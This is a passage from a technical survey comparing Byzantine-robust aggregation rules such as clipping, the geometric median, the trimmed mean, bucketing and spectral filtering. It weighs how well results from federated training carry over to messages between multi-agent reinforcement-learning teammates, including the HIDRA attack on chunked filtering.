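In one coordinate of the five-message example, with the centre at zero, $S$ averages 0.8 and $\delta = 0.2$, so $\tau = 2$. For messages with 50 such entries, the formula gives $\tau \approx 14$.

But $S$ includes only honest senders. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) objects that this breaks the assumption that nobody knows who is honest. The practical version by He et al. instead computes the threshold from the nearest neighbours, leaving out as much weight as might be corrupted. This threshold is slightly below the theoretical value, and it worked well in their experiments.

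Training appears to tolerate a poorly chosen threshold. Karimireddy and colleagues found that centred clipping stayed accurate at thresholds of 0.1, 10 and 1000. A threshold of 1000 presumably clipped almost nothing, so the attacks in that test probably did not rely on huge vectors. A threshold that is too low may just slow training down, since later rounds can make up for it.

The 2024 paper on gradient clipping proposes adaptive robust clipping, which sets the threshold from the messages themselves. The receiver ranks the messages by length and shortens the $k$ longest to the length of the next one, where

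$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{2f(n-f)}{n} \right\rfloor .$$

With five messages and $f = 1$, this method shortens the longest message to the length of the second longest. Because $k$ is at least $f$, no message remains longer than the longest honest one. Clipping adds at most $2f/(n-2f)$ to the coefficient $\kappa$ of the rule applied afterward. For the trimmed mean of five messages, the guaranteed $\kappa$ rises from 1/3 to 1.

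After clipping, the messages still have to be combined with a robust rule. If four honest teammates send (10, 0) and a corrupted one sends (−100, 0), adaptive clipping turns the corrupted message into (−10, 0). The plain average of the clipped messages is then (6, 0), while their trimmed mean is (10, 0).

Despite its weaker guarantee, adaptive clipping improved accuracy when Allouah and colleagues tested it on image recognition with 17 workers, one of them corrupted, and data that differed greatly between workers. Under the worst of five attacks, accuracy rose from 13.7% to 62.7% for the coordinate-wise median and from 40.7% to 60.5% for the trimmed mean, compared with 70% without an attacker. In a separate test on digits, the benefit disappeared when they made the model's initial weights five times larger. They also attribute the improvement in their theory to honest workers' gradients being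 small at the start of training, a condition with no obvious counterpart in run-time messages.

### Clipping as an M-estimator

Repeating centred clipping until the aggregate stops moving gives what statisticians call an M-estimator. This is the vector $z$ that minimizes a total loss,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell\left(\|m_j - z\|\right),$$

where $\ell$ assigns a penalty to each distance. With squared loss, the minimizer is the plain average.

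The influence function measures how strongly a small amount of contamination moves an estimator $T$. Let $P$ be the distribution of honest messages, and replace a share $\varepsilon$ of it with messages at a single point $x$, written $\Delta_x$. Then

$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T\left((1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon\Delta_x\right) - T(P)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For an M-estimator in one coordinate, the influence of a message at $x$ is proportional to the slope of the loss at $x$, so a bounded slope means bounded influence.

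Squared loss, $r^2/2$, has slope $r$, so a value's influence on the estimate grows without limit as its distance $r$ grows. Huber loss is the same up to a distance $\tau$, then continues as the straight line $\tau r - \tau^2/2$, so its slope never exceeds $\tau$. One pass of centred clipping is one step of gradient descent on the average Huber loss, with step size 1. In the example with the corrupted value of 49.6, the passes converge to 0.6 whether they start from 0 or 10.

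Tukey's biweight loss gives distant messages no pull at all. Its slope at distance $r$ is $r(1 - r^2/c^2)^2$ up to $r = c$ and zero beyond that. The table shows the pull of one message under each loss, with distances in standard deviations of the honest messages and the usual choice of $c = 4.685$.

| Distance from the estimate | Squared loss | Huber loss, $\tau = 2$ | Tukey's biweight |
|---|---|---|---|
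| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 2 | 0 |

Against Tukey's loss, an attacker has the most influence at a distance of about 2.1, where honest messages also occur. An honest message with rare content may get no weight. The loss can also have several minima. If three messages are near 0 and two are near 10, a search that starts at 10 stays there, even though the majority is near 0.

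*On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning* (Ye, Zhu and Ling, 2023) discusses iterative outlier scissor, which also rejects inputs completely. Each worker repeatedly discards neighbouring models that are far from the average of the models that remain.

### The geometric median

As $\tau$ approaches zero, the minimizer of Huber loss approaches the geometric median, the point with the smallest summed distance to all the messages:

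$$\mathrm{GM}(m_1, \dots, m_n) = \arg\min_z \sum_{j=1}^{n} \|m_j - z\| .$$

In one dimension, the geometric median is the ordinary median. In any dimension, every message pulls on the result with the same force regardless of distance, so a corrupted minority cannot move the result arbitrarily far. The geometric median has the same breakdown point as the ordinary median.

There is generally no closed formula for the geometric median. Liu, Bastianello and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning*, recommend approximating it with a smoothed version of Weiszfeld's algorithm, which repeatedly reweights the messages:

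1. Start from some point $z$, such as the plain average.
2. Compute each distance $r_j = \|m_j - z\|$, and raise any that is nearly zero to a small positive number.
3. Give message $j$ the weight $w_j = (1/r_j) / \sum_l (1/r_l)$.
4. Replace $z$ with $\sum_j w_j m_j$, and return to step 2 until $z$ barely moves.

Suppose four honest messages are at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a corrupted one is at (100, 0). The average is (20, 0). Starting there, the first pass gives the corrupted message a weight of 6% and moves $z$ to (5.9, 0). The next two passes reach (1.6, 0) and (0.74, 0), and the algorithm converges to (0.58, 0). Karimireddy and colleagues used three passes in their experiments, and He and colleagues used eight.

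The coordinate-wise median of these five messages is (0, 0), the same as the honest average. But if we rotate all the messages by 45 degrees, the coordinate-wise median is one unit away from the honest average. The geometric median rotates with the messages, so its distance from the honest average stays at 0.58. The axes of a learned message may be a largely arbitrary result of training, so a rule that doesn't depend on them is easier to predict.

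In a small group, an attacker can control the geometric median by copying an honest participant. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2023) give an example with three participants in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning*. Two honest participants have opposite goals, $\sigma$ and $-\sigma$, so the best compromise is 0. The group starts at $\sigma$, and the corrupted participant sends the same vector as the participant whose goal is $\sigma$. Because two of the three vectors are identical, the geometric median equals that vector and the group stays at $\sigma$. A receiver with three neighbours could lose all the information from one honest teammate this way. A plain average would still give that teammate a third of the weight, as would centred clipping if $\tau$ is large enough.

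The theoretical guarantees reflect this weakness. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues prove a coefficient $\kappa$ for the geometric median that matches the coordinate-wise median's up to a constant, so it also does not approach zero as the share of corrupted senders does. Dong and colleagues instead measure error against the largest honest deviation. Their coefficient for centred clipping does approach zero, but it applies only when at most a tenth of the senders are corrupted.

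### How the rules compare

| Rule | Breakdown point, five messages | Cost for $n$ messages of length $d$ | Set in advance | Depends on the axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 3/5 | $nd$ | nothing | yes |
| Trimmed mean, $b = 1$ | 2/5 | $nd \log n$ | upper limit on $f$ | yes |
| Centred clipping, trusted centre | none: output stays within $\tau$ of $v$ | $nd$ per pass | $\tau$ and $v$ | no |
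| Huber loss, fully minimized | 3/5 | $nd$ per pass | $\tau$ | no |
| Geometric median | 3/5 | $nd$ per pass | nothing | no |

Adaptive clipping also requires an upper limit on $f$, and its result depends on the choice of axes if the aggregation rule applied after it does. Tukey's loss has no single breakdown point, because the result depends on $c$ and on where the search starts.

Computation time matters for gradients with millions of entries, but even eight passes over five messages of 50 numbers take very little. For messages that small, the choice of method depends more on whether the receiver has a trustworthy centre. If it does, centred clipping limits the damage even from a corrupted majority. The geometric median needs neither a trusted centre nor tuning, but it can discard an honest minority.

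The experimental evidence for these rules comes from training. Karimireddy and colleagues tested centred clipping on gradients, and the 2024 clipping paper did the same for its adaptive version. He and colleagues tested clipped gossip on model parameters. All three sets of experiments included the geometric median. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) also includes it, and divides the aggregated gradient by its own length so that every training step has a fixed size. Doing the same to a run-time message would be risky, because the message's length may carry information. None of these experiments tested the rules on messages between acting agents. The influence cap still applies to such messages because it follows from the formula alone, but the accuracy figures do not show how well a team would act on clipped messages.

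## Whether honest teammates send similar messages

The second premise of the transfer argument is that honest messages are alike. Honest gradients are nearly alike if the workers' data come from one distribution. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) notes that the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median rely heavily on this similarity.

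Teammates' messages lack this similarity. In the grid-world teams that Blumenkamp and Prorok trained, each agent encodes its own local observation, so messages differ whenever the agents' surroundings do. Mitchell and colleagues assume that communication helps only by pooling these observations. If so, much of the variation among honest messages is useful information.

### Lookouts and scouts

Three lookouts could each watch a different direction and put a 1 in the entry for that direction if they see something there. If all three see something, their messages are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), the same as if nobody had seen anything. The average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which a policy can learn to interpret.

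The median's guarantee holds even here. Its squared distance from the average is 1/3, half the honest spread of 2/3. The geometric median does better in this case because the three messages form an equilateral triangle, so their geometric median and their average are both at its centre.

Robust aggregation can discard a warning that only one teammate sends. Suppose one of five teammates sees a danger and sends 1, while the other four send 0. The average is 0.2, which a policy can learn to treat as a warning. The median, the geometric median and the trimmed mean with $b = 1$ all return 0. The table shows how many teammates must see the danger before each rule's output reflects it.

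| Teammates sending 1, out of five | Average | Trimmed mean, $b = 1$ | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

The cars in the CommNet experiments were probably often in the same situation as the scout, because they sent certain vectors only from particular cells of the junction.

A more sophisticated rule of the same kind would not help, because Allouah and colleagues prove in *Fixing by Mixing* that every $(f, \kappa)$-robust rule must return 0 for these messages when $f = 1$. The definition has to hold for any four of the five senders, including the four who sent 0. Those four messages have no spread, so the definition allows no error.

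If the scout is honest and one of the other four is corrupted, the honest average is 1/4, so returning 0 gives a squared error of 1/16. The honest spread is 3/16, so the error is one third of the spread, and one third is the lowest $\kappa$ that any rule can have with five messages. The trimmed mean therefore discards the scout's message, the only one that matters, and still achieves the best possible guarantee.

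### The honest witness and the liar

The scout may be honest and have seen a danger, or there may be no danger and the scout may be lying. The receiver gets four 0s and the scout's 1 in both cases, so a rule that uses only the messages must produce the same output in both. A rule that ignores the scout when it is lying therefore also ignores it when it has seen a real danger. Adding randomness doesn't help, because each output still has the same probability in both cases.

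Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, describe the same problem in training. A worker whose update looks "weird" may be an attacker or may hold rare and valuable data, and the server cannot tell which. Li, Liu and Yi (2026) still face this problem in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*. They note that honest and corrupted workers are indistinguishable if honest data can differ without limit, so they assume a limit. The error that remains after training is proportional to that limit times $\kappa$.

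The argument shows only that the receiver must treat the witness and the liar alike. Whether it should heed a lone warning depends on how likely each is and how harmful each mistake would be. If missing a danger is 100 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, stopping is better whenever the warning has more than about a 1% chance of being true. But if the team stops for every warning, one corrupted sender can keep it from ever moving. A team that uses the median decides in advance to side with the majority on every kind of message.

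### Errors that no rule can avoid

The two-worlds argument also leads to lower limits on the error of training with unlike data. In their proof, Allouah and colleagues give $n-f$ workers a loss function with its minimum at 0 and the other $f$ workers one with its minimum at a distant point. The corrupted workers could be the $f$ at the distant point, or $f$ of those at 0. The algorithm receives the same gradients in both cases, so whatever model it settles on is wrong in at least one of them. In the worse case, the squared gradient of the honest workers' loss is at least

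$$\frac{1}{4} \cdot \frac{f}{n-2f} \, G^2 ,$$

where $G^2$ bounds how much the honest gradients differ. With one corrupted worker in five, this is $G^2/12$. Karimireddy and colleagues prove a similar limit and point out that it holds however long the algorithm runs.

A fixed bound $G^2$ is itself optimistic, because honest gradients may differ more when they are large. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore allow the honest spread to be as large as $G^2$ plus $B^2$ times the squared length of the average gradient. They prove that training can then tolerate corrupted workers only if

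$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} .$$

If $B^2 = 3$, one corrupted worker in five is too many. The theorem is about loss functions, so it does not apply directly to messages, but the scout example gives the same numbers. The honest messages average 1/4, and their spread of 3/16 is three times the square of that average, 1/16.

Training can get around these limits in a way that run-time messages cannot. If a model is large enough to fit every honest worker's data, all the honest gradients shrink to zero at the same point. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the optimum despite attackers, provided that the gradients do not differ too much along the way. Honest gradients become more alike as such a model improves, but messages may not, because better training does not make teammates see the same things. It may make their messages less alike as they learn to send more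 informative ones.

When honest inputs differ a lot, a robust rule can do worse than plain averaging. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) compares the two when attackers can only mislabel their training data, which limits the harm each attacker can do. The error bound for a robust rule grows with the differences between honest workers, while the bound for the plain average depends on the share of corrupted workers and the size of the disturbance they cause.

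A receiver may be in the same situation if it knows the range of valid messages. If it clips every entry to between 0 and 1, a liar can move the average of five messages by at most 0.2, and the scout's warning still counts toward the average. The receiver then has to decide how to respond to an average of 0.2, which may be the result of a lie.

### A median in the coverage task

Mitchell and colleagues tested a median on run-time messages in 2020. They used Blumenkamp and Prorok's coverage task, in which six agents try to visit every free cell of a 24-by-24 grid as quickly as possible. About 60% of the cells were free. Each agent saw the obstacles and covered cells in a 16-by-16 window and could exchange messages with agents up to 16 cells away.

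Mitchell and colleagues first trained an encoder to compress these observations, then kept it fixed while they trained the team's policy. The policy also received the agent's own observation through a separate channel, so the agent could still navigate without messages. Normally, each receiver added up its neighbours' transformed messages. For the test, Mitchell and colleagues replaced this sum with the median of each coordinate.

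They measured coverage at step 58, when six agents would finish if each reached a new cell at every step, and at step 345, when one such agent would finish alone. The table gives the percentage of free cells covered by step 58. Mitchell and colleagues propose confidence weighting, which shrinks messages that the receiver judges unlikely to be true. The attacker is again a self-interested agent.

| Team of six | Whole team | Each cooperative agent | Attacker |
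|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker, normal sum | 71.9 | 12.0 | |
| No attacker, confidence weighting | 70.4 | 11.7 | |
| No attacker, median | 50.9 | 8.5 | |
| No attacker, no communication | 45.9 | 7.6 | |
| Naive attacker, normal sum | 44.5 | 5.8 | 15.7 |
| Naive attacker, confidence weighting | 64.9 | 11.3 | 8.6 |
| Attacker trained against the median, median | 55.9 | 8.4 | 14.0 |
| Attacker trained against the weighting, confidence weighting | 56.5 | 8.3 | 15.1 |

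A second cooperative team, trained without the separate encoder, covered 70.8%, so normal aggregation gives about 71% with or without the encoder. Agents that moved at random, with a preference for uncovered cells, covered 44.7%.

Communication added 26 percentage points to the team's coverage, but only 5 when agents combined messages by taking the median. The median did stop the attack, since each cooperative agent covered 8.4% of the cells with an attacker present and 8.5% without one. The whole team's coverage was higher with the attacker (55.9% against 50.9%) because the attacker covered cells greedily. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the median filtered out most of the honest messages along with the false ones.

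By step 345, the median no longer reduced coverage. Each agent in an all-cooperative team had covered 16.4% of the cells with either the normal sum or the median, and 16.3% without communication. But this checkpoint is a poor test of communication, since agents moving at random reached 16.0%. The messages helped the team finish sooner, and the median removed most of that speed advantage.

The experiment probably overstates how much performance a team must lose by using a median. Mitchell and colleagues trained the cooperative policy with the sum and did not retrain it for the median, so the policy received inputs unlike those it was trained on. The median's output may also have been on the wrong scale. The normal formula divides each message by roughly the number of agents in range before adding the messages together. If the median replaced only the sum, as their description suggests, its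 output would have been up to six times too small. A team trained with the median might encode its observations differently and lose less performance.

Confidence weighting and the median perform about equally well under attack when each faces an attacker trained against it, at 56.5% and 55.9% respectively. Confidence weighting also has a higher figure of 64.9%, but that attacker had trained against an undefended team, so comparing it with the median's 55.9% is less fair. The advantage of confidence weighting is that it barely reduces performance when there is no attacker.

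A brief search found no later experiment that replaces the sum of teammates' run-time messages with a median or trimmed mean. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) lists defences for learned communication, including methods that detect and repair false messages, but does not list a median or trimmed mean.

Another defence on that list, AME, comes from *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022). It runs the policy on many small subsets of the messages and combines the resulting actions, by majority vote if the actions are discrete. With nine agents and subsets of two messages, it has a guarantee against two corrupted senders. Each receiver gets eight messages, which form 28 pairs, and the two corrupted senders appear in only 13 of them. But an honest witness appears in only 7, so it is outvoted too if nobody else reports the danger.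 According to the paper, larger subsets give the policy more information but are more likely to include a corrupted message.

### Checking messages against other evidence

One reply to the two-worlds argument is that teammates' fields of view often overlap. If three agents can see the same cell and one of them lies about it, the two honest reports outvote the lie. In general, a majority vote can withstand $f$ liars only if at least $2f+1$ agents report on the same fact. The scout's report doesn't meet this condition, and neither does the report of any of the three lookouts.

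Overlap also makes messages less valuable, because if a teammate can confirm a report, the receiver could have got the same information from that teammate. An attacker can still lie about anything that only it can see.

Agents' raw message vectors can differ even when their views overlap heavily. An obstacle to the left of one agent may be to the right of another, so their encoders can produce quite different vectors for it. In the coverage task, two agents eight cells apart in the same row share half their view, but the median still discarded most of the information in the team's messages.

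A receiver could instead compare only messages about the same thing. If every message were a map with labelled cells, the receiver could take the median for each cell using only the agents that can see it. The receiver would then keep the lookouts' reports, because only one lookout reports on each direction, but no other report would contradict a lookout that lied.

Learned embeddings have no such labels, so Mitchell and colleagues learn how similar two agents' messages should be, given their relative positions. Their confidence weights depend on whether the messages fit that pattern. This method requires every receiver to know where its neighbours are, and it helps most when agents are close together and least for a distant scout.

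Evidence can also come from outside the messages. In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023), each agent judges the messages it receives against its own local information. The two-worlds argument doesn't apply whenever the receiver's own observation would differ between the two worlds. For example, a car that can see an empty road can reject a report of an obstacle there. But cars need such reports mainly when their view is blocked, and then they can't check them this way.

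Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking a sender's past messages, or checking whether its behaviour matches its reports. An agent that reports a danger ahead and then drives straight on is probably lying. They did not test either idea, and the second works only if the receiver can see how the sender behaves.

### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

For federated learning, Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing to make unlike inputs more alike before applying a robust rule. The server shuffles the $n$ inputs, divides them into buckets of at most $s$, averages each bucket and passes the averages to a rule such as the median. Averaging reduces the expected squared differences between honest inputs by a factor of $s$. However, one corrupted input distorts its bucket's average, so the corrupted share can grow by the same factor. This limits the bucket size to $n/(2f)$, where $f$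 is the number of corrupted inputs. With five messages and one corrupted, buckets can hold at most two.

One test of bucketing used 20 workers, no attackers, and a set of handwritten digits in which some digits were much rarer than others. The median reached 97.7% accuracy when every worker's data came from the same distribution, but only 80.4% when the workers held different digits. In the second case, plain averaging still reached 98.8%, and buckets of two raised the median's accuracy to 95.6%. In another test, 5 of 25 workers copied one honest worker's updates. Bucketing raised the median's accuracy from 64.3% to 78.6%, compared with 92.7% for plain averaging.

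Much of this benefit probably comes from repetition. The server shuffles again in every round, so a worker whose update has no effect in one round may influence the next. A receiver, however, has to act on a single shuffle, and every possible shuffle loses the scout's warning. Five messages in buckets of two give three averages, one of which is 1/2 or 1 while the other two are 0, so their median is 0.

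Allouah and colleagues object to the randomness of bucketing, because an unlucky shuffle may leave the inputs as different as before. They propose nearest-neighbour mixing instead, which averages each input with its nearest neighbours, $n-f$ inputs in all. They tested it with 17 workers, 4 of them corrupted, whose shares of the digit data differed greatly. The table gives each method's accuracy under the worst of five attacks.

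| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Mixing can help the lookouts. With $f = 1$, each lookout's message is averaged with one other. If no two lookouts are paired with the same teammate, the mixed messages are (1/2, 1/2, 0), (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, 0, 1/2), and their median is (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). But all three original messages are equally far apart, so the pairing depends on how the receiver breaks ties, and other pairings can give a median of zero in one direction.

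Mixing cannot help the scout. It averages the scout's 1 with three 0s to get 1/4 and leaves the other four messages at 0, so the median is still 0. Any other $(f, \kappa)$-robust rule must also still return 0, because adding a mixing step changes $\kappa$ but keeps the rule robust.

The theoretical benefit of mixing is also confined to larger groups. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) gives the condition under which mixing improves a rule's guarantee:

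$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{\kappa}{8+9\kappa} .$$

The right-hand side is always below 1/9. With one corrupted sender, a receiver needs at least 11 messages to satisfy the condition under the general formula for the median's $\kappa$. Mixing improved accuracy in training with 4 corrupted workers out of 17, which is outside this limit, but there is no comparable result for a receiver that hears from four or five teammates.

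## How the error grows with the dimension of the message

In the five-message example, a corrupted sender can shift the median by about 0.30 standard deviations in every coordinate at once. The third premise of the transfer argument is that these shifts stay small when added together.

### Many small shifts

Suppose each message has $d$ independent entries and the honest ones are again standard normal. The figures here are illustrative calculations for that case. A corrupted sender that puts a huge value in every entry moves the median by 0.297 on average in each coordinate. By Pythagoras' theorem, the length of the whole shift is

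$$\sqrt{d \times 0.297^2} = 0.297\sqrt{d},$$

which is 0.6 for messages of 4 numbers, 2.4 for 64 and 9.5 for 1,024. The trimmed mean shifts slightly more, by 2.7 at $d = 64$. The geometric median works on whole vectors, but a very distant corrupted message still moves it by about $0.22\sqrt{d}$ when $d$ is large, or 1.8 at $d = 64$.

Random errors grow with dimension at the same rate as the attacker's shift. Apart from that shift, the median differs from the honest average by a random amount, about 0.33 in each coordinate, which gives an error vector of length 2.7 over 64 coordinates. The attacker's shift is worse because the attacker chooses its direction.

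Suppose a policy decides whether to brake by adding up the 64 entries of the aggregate, each with a weight of +1/8 or −1/8. Random errors largely cancel in this sum, so the score has a random error of 0.33, the same as a single entry. An attacker who knows the weights sends a huge value in every entry, with the same sign as that entry's weight. All 64 shifts push the score in the same direction and move it by $64 \times 0.297/8 \approx 2.4$. The score of the honest average has a standard deviation of 0.5, so this shift is almost five standard deviations. If the policy relied on a single entry, the attacker could move the score by only 0.30.

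### Why the literature disagrees about dimension

*Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) lists error bounds proportional to $\sqrt{d}$ for the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah and colleagues) reports an analysis that eliminates the dependence on dimension for the median and the trimmed mean. Both are right, because they compare the error with different quantities.

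*Fixing by Mixing* uses the honest spread, which is the total variance of the honest messages. Choudhary and colleagues use the largest variance in any single direction. The total variance is the sum of the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together, and the largest variance in any direction is the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$. The total is therefore at least $\lambda_{\max}$ and at most $d$ times as large. The table compares the two measures in the five-message example.

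| Entries per message | Attacker's shift of the median | Typical distance of an honest message from the honest average | Standard deviation of honest messages in any one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 64 | 2.4 | 6.9 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 9.5 | 27.7 | 1 |

The shift is always about a third of the distance in the third column, so a bound based on total variance doesn't need a factor for dimension. Relative to the last column, the shift grows with $\sqrt{d}$.

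In *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) define a stricter version of $(f, \kappa)$-robustness that replaces the total variance with $\lambda_{\max}$. They note that a rule with coefficient $\kappa$ under the old definition has a coefficient of at most $d\kappa$ under the new one. The coefficients apply to squared errors, so the factor $d$ becomes $\sqrt{d}$ for the error itself.

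Bolatov and colleagues use a third measure, which compares the error with the average distance of honest messages from their mean, without squaring either. Their coefficient for the coordinate-wise median includes a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, while the one for the geometric median doesn't. This factor comes from a proof step that converts a sum of absolute errors into a Euclidean length. For five messages of 64 numbers with one corrupted, their formula allows an error of 21 times the average honest distance. The bound based on total variance is much tighter for a group this small. The median's best coefficient for five messages is $\kappa = 1$, which implies an error of at most twice the average honest distance for any $d$.

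Variance in a single direction matters more to a receiver than total variance. A policy responds strongly to changes in some directions and hardly at all to others, and its training covered only the usual variation in each. An error of 2.4 may be small compared with the distance between two honest messages and still be far outside the training range in the direction that controls the brake. A bound based on total variance allows the attacker to concentrate the whole error in that direction.

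The penalty shrinks if honest messages vary mainly in a few directions. It depends on the total variance divided by $\lambda_{\max}$, which equals $d$ for independent entries of equal variance and 1 if all messages lie on a line. Trained messages probably fall somewhere in between. Das and colleagues found that message values of one number worked almost as well as values of 64 numbers at their harder junction, so the useful content there may have had few dimensions. An encoder that outputs 64 numbers may still spread that content over all of them.

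### Filtering along the direction of greatest variance

The median misses an attack spread over many coordinates because it is computed separately for each one. Suppose a corrupted message has a 1 in each of its 64 entries, and each entry is only one standard deviation from the honest mean. Along the diagonal, where honest messages also have a standard deviation of 1, the corrupted message is eight standard deviations from the mean.

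Choudhary and colleagues describe a family of algorithms that exploit this difference. The simplest, called filtering, needs an estimate of the honest $\lambda_{\max}$ in advance and works as follows:

1. Average the messages and find the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is below a threshold $\xi$, return the average.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each message lies from the average along that direction. Reduce each message's weight in proportion to the square of this distance, so that the farthest message gets no weight.
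4. Repeat with the new weights.

To move the average a long way, corrupted messages must lie far out in some direction, which raises the variance there. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the messages is corrupted and sits together at distance $D$ from the honest mean. These messages move the average by $\varepsilon D$ and add $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2$ to the variance. If the variance stays below $\xi$, then

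$$\varepsilon D \le \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon\,\xi}{1-\varepsilon}} ,$$

and this limit doesn't depend on $d$. The threshold has to exceed the honest variance by some margin, or the filter would discard honest messages. Theoretical work uses a factor of 9, and one implementation uses $\sqrt{20}$, about 4.5. With a factor of 9, an honest variance of 1 and a fifth of the messages corrupted, the average can move by 1.5. The median's shift is smaller than this for messages of fewer than about 25 numbers, so filtering is worthwhile only for longer ones.

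The *Trilemma* paper proposes a rule that needs no variance estimate, smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA). It considers every group of $n-f$ messages, finds each group's largest variance in any direction, and averages the group for which this is smallest. Under the stricter definition, its coefficient is

$$\kappa = \frac{4f}{n-f}\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2 ,$$

again without a factor for dimension. But the number of groups grows exponentially with $f$, and each requires a calculation of order $d^3$. According to *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (2023), a later rule called CAF reduces the exponential part of the cost and leaves the cubic part.

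### HIDRA

Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack, HIDRA, that exploits the computing time this filtering takes. Finding the direction of greatest variance exactly takes on the order of $d^3$ operations for vectors of $d$ numbers, or about 150 seconds on one processor core when $d$ is 10,000. The gradients of even a small image classifier contain hundreds of thousands of numbers, so practical implementations cut each vector into chunks of 1,000 numbers and filter each chunk separately.

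In each chunk, HIDRA places all the corrupted vectors at one point, opposite the honest average and just close enough to keep the variance below the threshold, so the filter removes none of them. Each chunk then has the largest error that the filter allows, and because the chunks are separate sets of coordinates, the errors combine by Pythagoras' theorem. With 320 chunks, the total is about 18 times the error in one. Splitting the vectors therefore makes the error grow with $\sqrt{d}$ again, which filtering was meant to prevent.

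The experiments tested HIDRA on 100 clients with similar data, a fifth of them corrupted. In several tests, accuracy fell from over 80% to below 10%. It fell from 94% to 7% on handwritten digits and by 62 percentage points on a harder set of colour photographs. Earlier attacks had reduced accuracy by less than five points under the same conditions. HIDRA also worked when the attacker could see only the gradients of the clients it controlled, although accuracy on the colour photographs then fell by 26 points.

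The HIDRA paper argues that the bottleneck is fundamental, because a fast aggregator of this strength would also give a fast way to find the direction of greatest variance for certain difficult inputs. This claim seems too strong when there are few vectors. The paper itself mentions approximate methods that take roughly $n^2 d$ operations, which is about 3 billion for 100 vectors of 320,000 numbers, compared with about $3 \times 10^{16}$ for the exact method. The HIDRA attack defeats implementations that split the vectors into chunks, but it doesn't show that chunking was necessary.

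Teammates' messages don't need chunking. The messages in CommNet had 50 or 128 numbers, well below the size of a single chunk, and at that length the calculation takes a fraction of a second. Filtering fails in a small team for a reason other than computing time.

### Five messages in 64 dimensions

A covariance matrix for messages of 64 numbers has 2,080 distinct entries, but five messages contain only 320 numbers. Five messages also vary in at most four directions, so a receiver can't learn from them how honest messages vary in the other 60.

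With only five messages, each one looks like an outlier in its own direction, so the filter discards honest messages even without an attacker. Suppose all five are honest, with a true variance of 1 in every direction. Their total variance around their own average is about 51, all of it in four directions, so the largest variance in one direction averages at least 12.8. This is above 9, the threshold at which the filter starts to discard messages.

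Choudhary and colleagues suggest estimating the honest variance from a clean sample. A team could do this by recording thousands of messages during training, which would give a better estimate of $\lambda_{\max}$. But the filter would still find the direction of greatest variance from only the five current messages and compare that variance with a threshold meant for large groups. A higher threshold would keep the honest messages but also let the attacker send more extreme ones, and a corrupted message at the same distance as the honest ones would pass anyway.

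SMEA avoids the threshold, and with five messages it has only five groups to compare. Its coefficient is then $16/9$, about 1.8, but the trimmed mean does better on the same measure. Four honest messages vary in at most three directions, so their total variance is at most three times the largest variance in one direction. The trimmed mean's coefficient is $1/3$ relative to the total variance, so it is at most 1 relative to the largest variance in one direction, whatever the length of the messages.

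This reflects how poorly four messages represent the distribution they come from, and it doesn't make the attacker's shift any smaller. In 64 dimensions, the largest variance of the four messages in any direction averages at least 16, although the true value is 1, so even a small coefficient allows a large error.

The theory of training shows the same dependence on sample size. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, give error rates that include the dimension. With $m$ workers, $s$ data points each and a corrupted share $\alpha$, the size of the remaining gradient is, up to constants and logarithms, of order

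$$\frac{\alpha\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{d}{\sqrt{sm}} + \frac{\sqrt{d}}{s} \;\;\text{(median)}, \qquad \frac{\sqrt{\alpha}}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{sm}} \;\;\text{(filtering)}.$$

Filtering removes $d$ from the term that depends on the attackers. The other term, $\sqrt{d}/\sqrt{sm}$, is ordinary sampling error, and Yin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid it. It shrinks as the number of workers or data points grows, but a receiver of teammate messages has only a few senders in place of those workers.

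### Outside the convex hull

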